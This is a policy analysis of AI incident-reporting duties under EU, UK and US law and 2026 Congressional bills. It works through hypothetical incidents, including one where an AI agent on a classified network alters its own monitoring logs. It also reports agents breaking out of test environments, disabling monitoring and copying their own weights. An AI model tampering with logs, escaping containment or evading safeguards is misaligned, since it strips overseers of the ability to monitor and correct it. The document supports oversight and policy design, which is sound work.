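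Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work and to keep what they receive confidential. It protects trade secrets, national security and information classified under EU or national law, among other interests. As Arnold and Llerena point out, Article 78(5) lets these bodies share confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements, so a report sent to the Commission could later help US officials.

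None of this lifts the American restrictions on giving classified information to foreigners. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007, but it covers exchanges between them, not reports from companies. The AI Act has no equivalent of California's section 5(d), under which the state's law yields to federal contracts.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

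Article 73 imposes a separate reporting duty on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. These providers must report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover reports under Article 55.

Article 73 has little practical effect yet, because July's amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has probably formally applied since August 2026, but it has no systems to cover until those dates. The amendments did not postpone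 the duties for general-purpose models.

Article 73 is unlikely ever to apply to a classified deployment, because it covers systems rather than models, and the military exclusion clearly includes systems.

### The Commission's inquiries

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, require access to a model for evaluation, order providers to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover. The Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

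OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the agents that broke out of their test environments over the summer, in the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three cases. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

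*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a serious legal objection. Article 2(8) expressly exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also would not cover tests of a model that was already on sale in the EU.

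The Commission is therefore willing to test the limits of an exemption that names AI models. It might not accept that a military exclusion also covers models when it names only systems. But it has reasons to be more careful with defence. European governments guard their powers over national security closely, and a dispute with the Pentagon would be much harder to manage than one with OpenAI. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, which suggests that it wants a European connection, and Incident A might not have one.

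The EU AI Act's reporting duty is still poorly defined. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act, although California's officials had decided that it fell below their threshold. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office. However, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. If the threshold is uncertain for a civilian incident that the AI Office already knows about, a developer could easily decide that a secret one need not be reported.

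### Incidents A and B under EU rules

Incident A meets the definition of a serious incident fairly easily. People died, and the word "indirectly" should cover a false detail that reached a commander through an intelligence summary. A human made the decision to strike, which helps to exclude A from California's law but doesn't exclude it from this definition. If the military used a model that is also on sale in the EU, the developer would arguably have to report within ten days of learning that the model was involved.

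American secrecy law would still stop a developer that knew of the incident from explaining it. A company would probably rather risk an EU fine than break that law, especially since the AI Office would struggle to discover the incident or prove what the company knew. At best, the company could lawfully ask the department to approve a short unclassified notice, which might not satisfy the code.

Incident B is not a serious incident under the Act, because the definition requires actual harm or disruption and nobody was harmed. It might still count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, since an agent that alters logs without permission has interfered with the security of a computer system. But if the logs covered only maintenance requests, the breach would be hard to call serious.

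B could still reach the AI Office through a different report. Before selling a model, signatories must send the AI Office a report on its systemic risks and how they manage them, as the law firm BCLP explains. The code includes loss of control among those risks and requires signatories to update the report when they have reason to think their assessment no longer holds. If the developer reproduced the log tampering on its commercial model, it could describe those results in an update without mentioning the Secret network. For a near miss, this route is probably more useful than the incident-reporting duty.

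### Britain

Britain has no law that requires frontier developers to report AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release, but it relies on companies to cooperate. A British developer that sells its model in the EU must still meet the duties in Article 55.

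British secrecy law does bind developers that work for the government. The main statute is the Official Secrets Act 1989, because the National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, which dealt with spying. Under the 1989 Act, a government contractor commits an offence by making a damaging disclosure about defence without lawful authority. A disclosure is damaging if, for example, it harms, or would be likely to harm, the armed forces' ability to do their job. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

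An engineer who found incident B on a British military network could argue that a general remark about log editing would cause no damage. The prosecution would have to prove damage, and a "Secret" marking alone would not do that. But the engineer could not rely on having acted in the public interest. In *R v Shayler* (2002), which concerned a former MI5 officer, the House of Lords held that the Official Secrets Act 1989 provides no such defence. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended one in 2020, along with an independent commissioner to receive concerns about wrongdoing, but the National Security Act 2023 included neither.

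The Ministry of Defence published its own AI rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. They require each part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, so an official who discovers a failure should at least know whom to tell. But JSP 936 is internal policy, not legislation, so it can bind a supplier only through a contract and gives civilian regulators no right to be told about a failure.

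On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter, so a domestic reporting duty may not come soon.

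The compact's negotiators have a precedent for leaving out classified systems. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the EU and the United States all signed. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

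## What must already be reported inside the US government?

Federal rules already require many reports within the US government, and these avoid many of the obstacles to telling California or Brussels. But the people who wrote those rules were mostly thinking of hackers, accidents and lawbreakers, and none of the main rules has a category for an AI model that misbehaves. The law firm Wiley found in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (June 2026) that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents. The House proposal that Wiley was describing would create one for the Department of Defense. For now, officials generally have to report an AI failure only if it also counts as another kind of reportable event.

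| Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident on a contractor's unclassified system that holds defence information | 72 hours after discovery | Department of Defense |
| Cyber incident related to a contractor's cloud service | No deadline in the standard clause | Department of Defense |
| Cyber incident on a contractor's classified system | Immediately | The defence security office that approved the system |
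| A contractor's loss or compromise of classified information | Promptly, once an inquiry confirms it | The agency that supervises the contractor's security |
| Safety mishap | Depends on severity | Chain of command and the service's safety centre |
| Possible violation of the law of war | As fast as possible | Chain of command |
| Questionable intelligence activity | Quarterly, or immediately if serious | The department's intelligence oversight official |
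| Illegal intelligence activity, or a significant intelligence failure | Promptly for illegal activity; no fixed number of days for a failure | Congressional intelligence committees |
| Security failure likely to do significant harm to national security | 30 days after the department confirms it | Armed services committees |

### Cyber incidents

The 72-hour deadline comes from *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a standard contract clause in the DFARS, the defence supplement to the federal procurement rules. A July memorandum from the Department of War (2026) still relies on the clause, so this year's rewrite of the procurement rules evidently did not remove it. The clause covers unclassified systems that hold sensitive defence information, so it does not apply to a failure on a Secret network. It may not even apply to the theft of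 a commercial model's weights from the developer's offices, if neither the files nor the machine was related to the department's work.

The clause for cloud providers, DFARS's *252.239-7010 Cloud Computing Services* (2023), suits classified AI better. The contractor must report "all cyber incidents" related to the cloud service it provides, whether or not the system is classified. It must also put the same terms in any subcontract that may involve cloud services, so a developer that works through an integrator can have its own duty to report. Reports go through a website on the open internet, so the contractor would need another way to send classified details. The Federal Register's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information, Cyber Incident Reporting, and Cloud Computing* estimates about 16,000 submissions a year from almost 2,000 companies under these and related rules, so the department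 is used to hearing from contractors. However, AI agreements signed as "other transactions" may leave out both clauses.

Under eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, cleared companies must also immediately report any cyber incident on a classified system that the department's security office has approved for them. This would cover a developer's own Secret laboratory but probably not a model on a military command's network. The report must describe the technique used, include a sample of any malicious software the company has isolated, and summarise the defence information at risk. These details are useful for investigating a break-in but reveal little about why an AI agent did something strange.

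On its own networks, the department relies on its cyber defenders. A 2012 Joint Chiefs of Staff manual sorts events into numbered categories, including intrusions, malicious software and rule-breaking by authorised users. Category 8 is for suspicious activity that defenders are still investigating. Category 9 is for "explained anomalies", events such as a system malfunction that turn out not to be malicious and fit no other category.

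These procedures may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) ordered new incident-reporting standards for national security systems, the legal category that includes classified networks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to recommend reporting thresholds. An interagency committee then had 60 days to update its policies, and agencies had another 60 days to update their procedures. If everyone used the full time, agencies would finish in about December 2026. The memorandum does not define an incident, so officials could choose thresholds that cover an AI agent interfering with its monitoring. Reports would go to the NSA director or to the government's senior information officers.

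### Exposed secrets and stolen weights

An AI model can expose classified information, for example by putting a detail from a restricted compartment into a summary for readers without access to it. If this happens on a contractor's system, the company must immediately begin an inquiry and promptly report any loss or compromise the inquiry confirms. The supervising agency eventually informs the agency that awarded the contract. Some Air Force contracts also require the company to notify the contracting office directly, under DAFFARS's *5352.204-9002 Security Incident Reporting and Procedures* (2024).

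The company's final report must give the name and social security number of whoever was primarily responsible, that person's record of earlier violations, and any disciplinary action. These requirements make sense when an employee leaves a document on a train. If a model caused the incident, the company might name the engineer who set its permissions, or conclude that no individual was responsible. In either case, the company isn't required to report whether the model would do the same thing again.

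The same regulation probably provides the most reliable channel for reporting stolen model weights. A cleared contractor must promptly send the FBI a written report of actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations. The duty doesn't depend on whether the stolen files were classified, so it could cover a foreign spy copying a commercial model from the developer's headquarters.

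### Accidents and civilian deaths

The military's rules for safety mishaps are in DoD Instruction 6055.07, which the department issued in 2011 and amended in 2018. A mishap is, roughly, an unplanned event that damages property or injures somebody. The most serious class includes deaths, permanent total disabilities and damage above a threshold the department set at $2.5 million in 2019. The cause doesn't matter, so a drone crash or an overheated data centre would count if an AI agent caused it. A false sentence in a document would count only if it led to an accident.

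Other rules cover combat deaths. Directive 2311.01, from 2020, requires military personnel to report an incident when credible information suggests a possible violation of the law of war, even if the commander hasn't decided that one occurred. It also requires some contracts to impose this duty on company employees who work alongside the forces. Under Instruction 3000.17, from December 2023, commands must assess reports of harm to civilians whether or not anyone broke the law. It is less clear how fully they still do this, because news organisations reported in March 2025 that the department planned to close its civilian-harm offices.

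An investigation under either set of rules could find that an AI error contributed to a strike. But the harm or possible violation triggers the report, and an investigator who finds an outdated target file may have no reason to look further. Any of these instructions could also have newer versions than the best-known ones, since the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, shows that it was still amending and renaming instructions in mid-2026.

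### Questionable intelligence activities

Defense Department Directive 5148.13, from 2017, governs the reporting of "questionable intelligence activities", meaning those that someone has reason to believe may break the law, a presidential order or the department's own policy. Personnel report them through their chain of command, an inspector general or a lawyer. The department's oversight official passes them to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small body that advises the President. Serious or highly sensitive cases must be reported immediately, and the rest go into quarterly reports.

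This channel covers misuse much better than malfunction. An analyst who compiled files on American protesters without authority would probably have done something reportable, whether they used an AI model or a spreadsheet. If the analyst also broke an order of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the government would have to tell that court, one of the few recipients of such reports outside the executive branch.

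### Autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the Department of Defense's main policy on weapons that select or attack targets without further human action. One of its aims is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, mostly through requirements for design, testing and senior approval before the military uses a weapon. It does not appear to create a separate procedure for reporting failures afterwards. If a drone attacked the wrong vehicle, the military would instead report the incident through the mishap, law-of-war or civilian-harm channels.

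In June 2026 the President gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive. No new version appears to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline. The department has revealed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders would find it hard to judge how well the old version works. A provision recorded in AGORA requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives the directive, and to give the reason and expected duration. Such a notice would tell Congress that the department had allowed a risk, not that a system had failed.

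### Notice to Congress

The National Security Act of 1947 requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including any significant intelligence failure. The President must also ensure that the committees promptly hear about illegal intelligence activities. Agencies cannot withhold information from the committees just because it is classified, although the duty to inform them allows for the protection of exceptionally sensitive sources and methods.

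The armed services committees have a narrower right to be told about security failures. Under section 2723 of title 10 of the US Code, the Secretary of Defense must notify them when a security failure or a compromise of classified information is likely to do significant harm to national security. The department must also notify the defence committees within 48 hours of certain lethal operations outside areas of active conflict. Congress might learn of a strike from such a notice without learning that a model had supplied bad information for it.

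In each case the executive branch decides whether an event is "significant" or likely to do significant harm. An agency that thinks of an AI error as an ordinary software fault could fail to report it without meaning to hide anything.

### What happened to the 2024 memorandum

The Biden administration had begun to write rules specifically for AI. National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, directed agencies to monitor, assess and reduce the risks of their own AI systems. Its companion framework applied stricter rules to "high-impact" uses, such as those that could seriously affect someone's rights or safety. Agencies had to test these systems in realistic conditions, monitor them regularly and inventory them annually. They also had to set up ways for staff to report misuse, and to extend whistle-blower protections to people who worked with AI. The framework gave agencies a reason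 to collect reports specifically about AI, but it did not create a central office to receive reports of every incident.

Neither document is still in force, because President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies may have kept some procedures they wrote under the old framework, because the new memorandum directs them to revise their policies once new guidance arrives.

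NSPM-11's definition of "AI incident response" covers preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, whether or not somebody caused it on purpose, and expressly includes technical malfunctions. But the phrase appears nowhere else in the memorandum. The drafters may have cut a requirement that used it, or they may have meant it for the guidance to come.

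That guidance could still fill the gap. The memorandum gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The policy is meant to be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies, which require those agencies to monitor high-impact AI after deployment. A classified annex was due at the same time, and a joint strategy on AI risk was due a month later. The governance policy does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether "reporting" means reporting failures or counting how many AI tools an agency has adopted.

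The privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). It is too early to know whether that criticism is fair on incident reporting, but the government has removed a published set of duties and has not yet published a replacement.

### The defence act and the AI strategy

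Congress added several AI requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity and governance policy for all AI used within the Department of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The policy must address risks such as poisoned training data, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Section 1513 adds security requirements for buying AI.

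Section 1533 is closer to incidents A and B because it concerns how well models work. It directs the department to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing models, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethics. Before a model reaches a Secret network, a good assessment might catch its tendency to invent facts or alter logs. Section 6603 similarly requires testing standards for the intelligence agencies and addresses the use of publicly available models in classified environments. Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign governments.

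The Research Service's summary lists no duty to report a model's failure after deployment. The department could add one to its new policies, but section 1512 requires it to extend its existing cybersecurity frameworks. A reporting rule based on those frameworks might again focus on attackers and give little attention to a model's unprompted misbehaviour.

The defence AI strategy of January 2026 does not appear to establish any procedure for reporting incidents. It mostly concerns speed, ordering the department to adopt new models soon after their public release and arguing that moving too slowly is a greater danger than imperfect alignment. Its best-known instruction requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts. The strategy also creates a board that can waive internal requirements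 not set by statute, which could in principle include some of the department's own reporting rules.

### Incidents A, B and C inside the government

Incident A, the fabricated detail that contributed to a deadly strike, should lead to several reports. The command would have to assess the civilian deaths, and if there were credible evidence of a law-of-war violation, somebody would have to report that too. False intelligence that helped kill civilians also looks like a significant intelligence failure, so the intelligence committees should be told. The incident probably isn't a safety mishap, because the weapon worked and the forces meant to strike the site.

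All of these reports could be complete without mentioning the model, because the analyst or the commander who relied on the summary could look like the cause. The Minab strike showed that Congress may not quickly learn what went wrong, even after a visible disaster.

Incident C, the forbidden surveillance, has a clear reporting channel if it may have broken the law or the department's policy. NSPM-11 prohibits using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which strengthens the case for calling the incident a questionable intelligence activity. But a developer's contract can forbid surveillance that the law allows, as the terms Anthropic wanted might have done. If the analyst broke only the contract, the intelligence oversight rules would not require anyone to report it, though the contracting office might care if it found out.

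Incident B, in which an agent altered its monitoring logs, is the hardest to match to an existing reporting rule. The mishap rules don't cover it, because it injured nobody and damaged no property. It probably wasn't an illegal intelligence activity either, although it might count as a questionable one if the logs existed to check whether analysts were searching for information about Americans.

The cyber rules come closest, and their wording fits B well. Under the DFARS clauses, a cyber incident is an action taken through computer networks that compromises a system or could harm it or its information. "Compromise" includes a breach of a system's security policy in which an unauthorised modification, even an unintentional one, may have occurred. Neither definition mentions a human attacker. Federal information-security law is broader, covering anything that endangers the integrity of information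 without lawful authority or violates an acceptable-use policy. A contractor that hosted the agent in its cloud would therefore have a good reason to report B.

The word "unauthorised" allows a different conclusion. If the operators gave the agent permission to write to the folder that held its logs, perhaps by mistake, an administrator could say that the agent used only the access it had. A safety researcher would answer that permission to write new entries does not cover changing old ones. On a military network, though, the administrator would probably make the first decision, and could close the case as an explained anomaly after finding no intruder or malicious software.

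In practice, therefore, B falls between the categories, even though the cyber definitions are broad enough to include it. A cyber defender needs to know whether an enemy got in. Once that is ruled out, the existing rules give the defender little reason to ask whether the same model would alter its logs on another network. NSPM-11 requires the AI that agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines partly as the ability to monitor it. An agent that edits its own logs does not meet that requirement, but the memorandum does not specify who must report the failure.

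### Does anyone have to tell the developer?

None of these channels appears to give the developer a general right to hear about an incident. The DFARS allows, but does not require, the department to share some of what contractors report with organisations that could help diagnose a cyber incident, which could include a developer. NSPM-11 tells agencies to form security partnerships with AI companies that "may include" sharing intelligence about threats. A developer might get a warning about foreign hackers this way, but a false sentence in an intelligence summary isn't that kind of threat.

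The government's process for handling software vulnerabilities comes closest to a duty to report. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it for review. Officials from several agencies then decide whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret for uses such as spying. If they decide to tell the vendor, the agency should normally do so within seven business days.

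An official could argue that B reveals a vulnerability in a commercial product and should enter this process. But the charter was written for flaws in ordinary software and hardware, and it excludes poor configuration and the misuse of available features. An agent that altered its logs with permissions its operators had given it could fall under either exception. Even if the flaw entered the process, the reviewers could decide to keep it secret.

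Telling the developer might not be enough to fix the commercial model. The DFARS cloud clause covers data that a contractor creates or obtains by processing government data, which would probably include records of what the agent did. The contractor may use those data only to manage the government's service, unless the contracting officer approves another use in writing. A developer that received the altered logs might therefore need permission to use them to retrain its commercial model. Under NSPM-11, the developer also could not make any material change to the military's copy without the government's knowledge and approval.

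## What would the 2026 bills in Congress change?

Three proposals in Congress would make AI failures reportable even when they don't also count as cyberattacks, accidents or crimes. An early version of the House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 included a reporting programme inside the Department of Defense. Two Senate bills would make contractors tell the department about stolen model weights, security vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour. None of the three had become law by 7 December 2026.

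### Where the bills stand

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year. This year's House version is H.R. 8800 and the Senate's is S. 4784 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach the bill to a voter-identification measure that Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass.

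Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told members who disliked parts of the bill that the vote was "just a single step in a long process", according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In mid-October, the House's text and the one the Senate committee had approved were still separate. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two.

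By 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was planning to pass the defence act as part of a year-end package that would also keep the government open after 11 December. Thune said the act had "come together" well enough to pass if it were attached to another bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). On 7 December, the Senate was still assembling the package and House leaders were balking at it, according to *Thune Tests Johnson with Senate Megabill* (Political Wire, 2026), which quotes the newsletter Punchbowl News.

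The final AI provisions are therefore not settled. The reporting programme described below comes from a House subcommittee's text of May 2026. The House may have changed or dropped the programme before its July vote, and negotiators may have done so since.

The two Senate bills are further from becoming law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656 on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, put forward the second bill, which the press reported in October. Neither appears to have had a vote. Unless negotiators add them to the defence act, both will lapse in early January, and any new versions will go to a Congress where Democrats control the House.

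### A programme inside the department

Section 1501 of House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a central programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI failures across the Department of Defense. It defines a "covered AI incident" as an event in which an AI system does at least one of four things:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
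- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails;
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability, either in real use or in a realistic test environment;
- operates in a way that could, in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, have caused significant unintended harm.

The fourth part covers near misses, which existing rules often leave out. The definition is far wider than California's because it doesn't require a death or deception by the model. It applies on both classified and unclassified networks. The programme would also accept reports of "covered AI vulnerabilities", meaning exploitable weaknesses or systemic problems that could, for example, affect a mission or lead to unauthorised behaviour.

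A definition this broad could produce too many reports, because language models often get facts wrong and somebody could have relied on almost any of those errors. The words "materially" and "significant" would let the department ignore trivial cases, but also some serious ones.

The Secretary of Defense would have to require "prompt reporting" of incidents and vulnerabilities to a designated official. The text doesn't set a deadline in days or specify who has to report, so the department would have to decide both. The official would then sort each one by whether it needs a response across the whole department, within one programme, or locally.

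This sorting matters because the strictest duties apply only to department-wide problems. For these, someone must write a corrective action plan, and the department must confirm that it has carried out the plan's mitigation measures before it continues to use the system. Under a strict reading, the department would have to stop using a faulty model until somebody fixed it. However, the text refers to mitigation measures "if any", so a plan without any might satisfy the requirement. For a problem within one programme, the section requires only that the Secretary coordinate whatever response seems appropriate, such as retesting or limits on use. An official under pressure to keep a popular tool running would therefore have a reason to call its failures local.

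Section 1501 would also set up a protected way for troops, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors "at any tier" to report in good faith. Subcontractors could include a developer whose model reaches the military through an integrator such as Palantir. The department could not punish someone, or take action against a company's contract, solely because of such a report. The Secretary would also have to establish procedures to protect any classified information in it. The engineer from incident B could therefore lawfully send the altered logs without first working out which sentences were classified.

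The protection restrains only the department, so an employer could still dismiss an engineer whose report embarrassed the company. The word "alone" would also let the department act against a contractor if it could cite another reason. The protection covers only reports to the department, so it would not help an engineer who told colleagues at the developer's headquarters.

From 2027 to 2031 the Secretary would send the congressional defence committees an annual report with the number of incidents and vulnerabilities in each category, the main trends and any recommended policy changes. The report would have to be unclassified but could have a classified annex. Neither the department nor the committees would have to publish it. If either did, the public would have its first official count of military AI failures, although the department could put most of the explanation in the annex.

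Another part of the subcommittee text, section 1513, is relevant to incident A. (The fiscal 2026 act has an unrelated section 1513.) The subcommittee's version would require the department to update its policies on autonomous weapons and extend them to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The new policies would have to cover testing, human involvement and auditability. The current directive is about weapons, but the new rules could also cover an intelligence summary that contributes to a strike. The section wouldn't create another reporting channel, but investigators could trace a false detail to a model more easily if the department had to keep auditable records.

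### Reporting by contract

Gillibrand's S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would put a reporting clause into the department's AI contracts. New contracts would need the clause starting 30 days after the bill became law, and the department would have 90 days to add it to existing ones. The bill covers contracts "or other agreements", which should include "other transactions".

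A contractor would have 72 hours after discovery to report:

- theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including an attempt by a model to copy its own weights out;
- attempts by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive information or systems related to an AI model;
- a compromise of the software, hardware, cloud or data supply chain behind the model;
- poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, system prompts (a model's standing instructions), safety filters or monitoring systems, among other things.

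A contractor would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior". That phrase covers deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action, and materially increased ability to carry out cyberattacks or help with chemical or biological weapons. It also covers any other behaviour that poses a significant risk to national security or to the department's operations. A contractor would not have to report behaviour it had already disclosed to the department. The Secretary could require contractors to report other kinds of incident, but the bill sets no deadline for those reports.

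The clause would apply to any model that the contractor developed, trained, hosted or provided, even if the military doesn't use it. If the bill had been in force in July, OpenAI would probably have had to tell the department about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It would probably also have had to report its later discovery that internal agents could disable monitoring. This breadth could help with classified deployments, because the department might learn of a dangerous tendency in a civilian model before the same tendency appeared on a Secret network.

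Two gaps in the bill could undo much of this. First, the duty applies only to companies that develop or provide a "frontier artificial intelligence model", and a model counts as one only if the Secretary designates it. The bill sets no computing threshold like California's and no deadline for designations, so a Secretary who disliked the law could designate very few models.

Second, the bill does not require a main contractor to include the clause in its subcontracts. If Palantir holds the contract and supplies a developer's model, Palantir would have to report what it discovers. The developer knows far more about the training data and the security of the weights, but it might have no contract with the department, in which case the clause would not cover it. Lawmakers could fix this fairly easily, since the standard defence clause on cloud computing already extends to subcontractors.

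Reports would go to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Each report would have to describe, as far as the company knew, the incident, its dates, the affected model, the suspected cause, the possible effect on missions and the company's response. The Secretary would pass the reports to the contracting officer, the department's digital, information and acquisition chiefs, Cyber Command and the AI security centre at the National Security Agency, and could also send them to other federal agencies.

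Within seven days of receiving an initial report, the Secretary would have to notify both armed services committees. The same deadline would apply when the department discovered a covered incident itself, which is an important addition, because Congress now depends largely on officials deciding that a failure is significant. (The bill refers here to reports under subsection (b), which deals with guidance. The drafters must have meant subsection (c).)

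S. 4656 also has rules for "high-consequence" uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting. Before the military used each such application in operations, a senior official would have to check that it had adequate logs and continuous monitoring, and then approve it. The department would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first used a new category of application. Members of Congress would then know that a system existed, and could ask about its failures.

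### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The second Senate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, focuses more on the companies' security practices. Vincent reports that it would give the Secretary 180 days to issue regulations for contractors that have AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more, with some further conditions.

These companies would have to describe their security measures and who can access their model weights and training. They would also have to report suspected incidents and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. At least every 90 days, each company would have to certify that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour after discovering that the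 problem was material.

The seven-day period in the Banks–Gillibrand bill may start later than in S. 4656. Under S. 4656, the period begins when the company discovers a behaviour that the department's guidance lists, or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. If the period in the Banks–Gillibrand bill begins only when the company discovers that the issue *is* material, a company could spend weeks investigating an agent's odd behaviour before the period began. California's law has a similar weakness.

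The $100 million threshold would spare small suppliers, but it is a poor measure of risk. In 2025 the department gave four frontier AI companies contracts worth "up to" $200 million each. Such a contract might meet the threshold if the bill counts its ceiling, but not if the bill counts what the department actually spends. A developer could also fall below the threshold, however widely the military used its model, if the military got the model through an integrator or used its open weights for free.

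| | Section 1501 | S. 4656 | Banks–Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Failures, near misses and vulnerabilities in the department's AI | Weight theft, foreign access attempts, supply-chain compromise, data poisoning, vulnerabilities, concerning behaviour | Weight theft and other security incidents, vulnerabilities, concerning behaviour |
| Who reports | Left to the Secretary; personnel and contractors may use the protected channel | Contractors that develop or provide a designated frontier model | AI contractors with deals of $100 million or more |
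| Recipient | A designated official, with annual reports to the defence committees | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, then other defence offices and the armed services committees | Department of Defense |
| Deadline | "Prompt" | 72 hours or 7 days; the department then has 7 days to notify Congress | 72 hours or 7 days; certification at least every 90 days |
| Classified information | The Secretary sets procedures to protect it; the annual report may have a classified annex | The Secretary sets procedures to protect it; no duty to disclose it in breach of secrecy rules | Probably left to the regulations |
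| Public output | None required, though the annual report must be unclassified | None | None known |

### Which way the information flows

Under the Senate bills, information would mainly go from companies to the department. This would help if a developer noticed a problem in its laboratory that the military had not seen, but it would help much less with an incident on a classified network, where the military usually has the evidence.

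If an administrator on a Secret network discovered that an agent had altered its logs, S. 4656 would give the Secretary seven days to tell the armed services committees. The reporting section would not require anyone to tell the company that trained the agent. The company would have to file its own report within days of discovering the problem, but it might never discover it.

Section 1501 comes closer to informing the developer. The programme must include a way to give "timely access to" logs, system data and model information, and to share them, when analysis or response requires it. The text doesn't specify who shares with whom, so a department lawyer could read it as a way to get model information from companies, while a developer could read it as a way to get the logs of a failure from the department. The programme would be better if it did both.

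The department may also have a practical reason to contact the developer. If it decides that a flaw needs a department-wide response, and only retraining will fix the flaw, it can hardly write a useful corrective plan without the developer, which does the training. For a local problem, an administrator could restrict the agent's permissions without involving the developer.

None of the three proposals appears to give civilian users of the same model a right to a warning. Section 1501 aims to improve AI systems within the Department of Defense and encourages the department to spread lessons "as appropriate". S. 4656 would allow, but not require, the Secretary to forward a report to a civilian agency such as the Department of Commerce.

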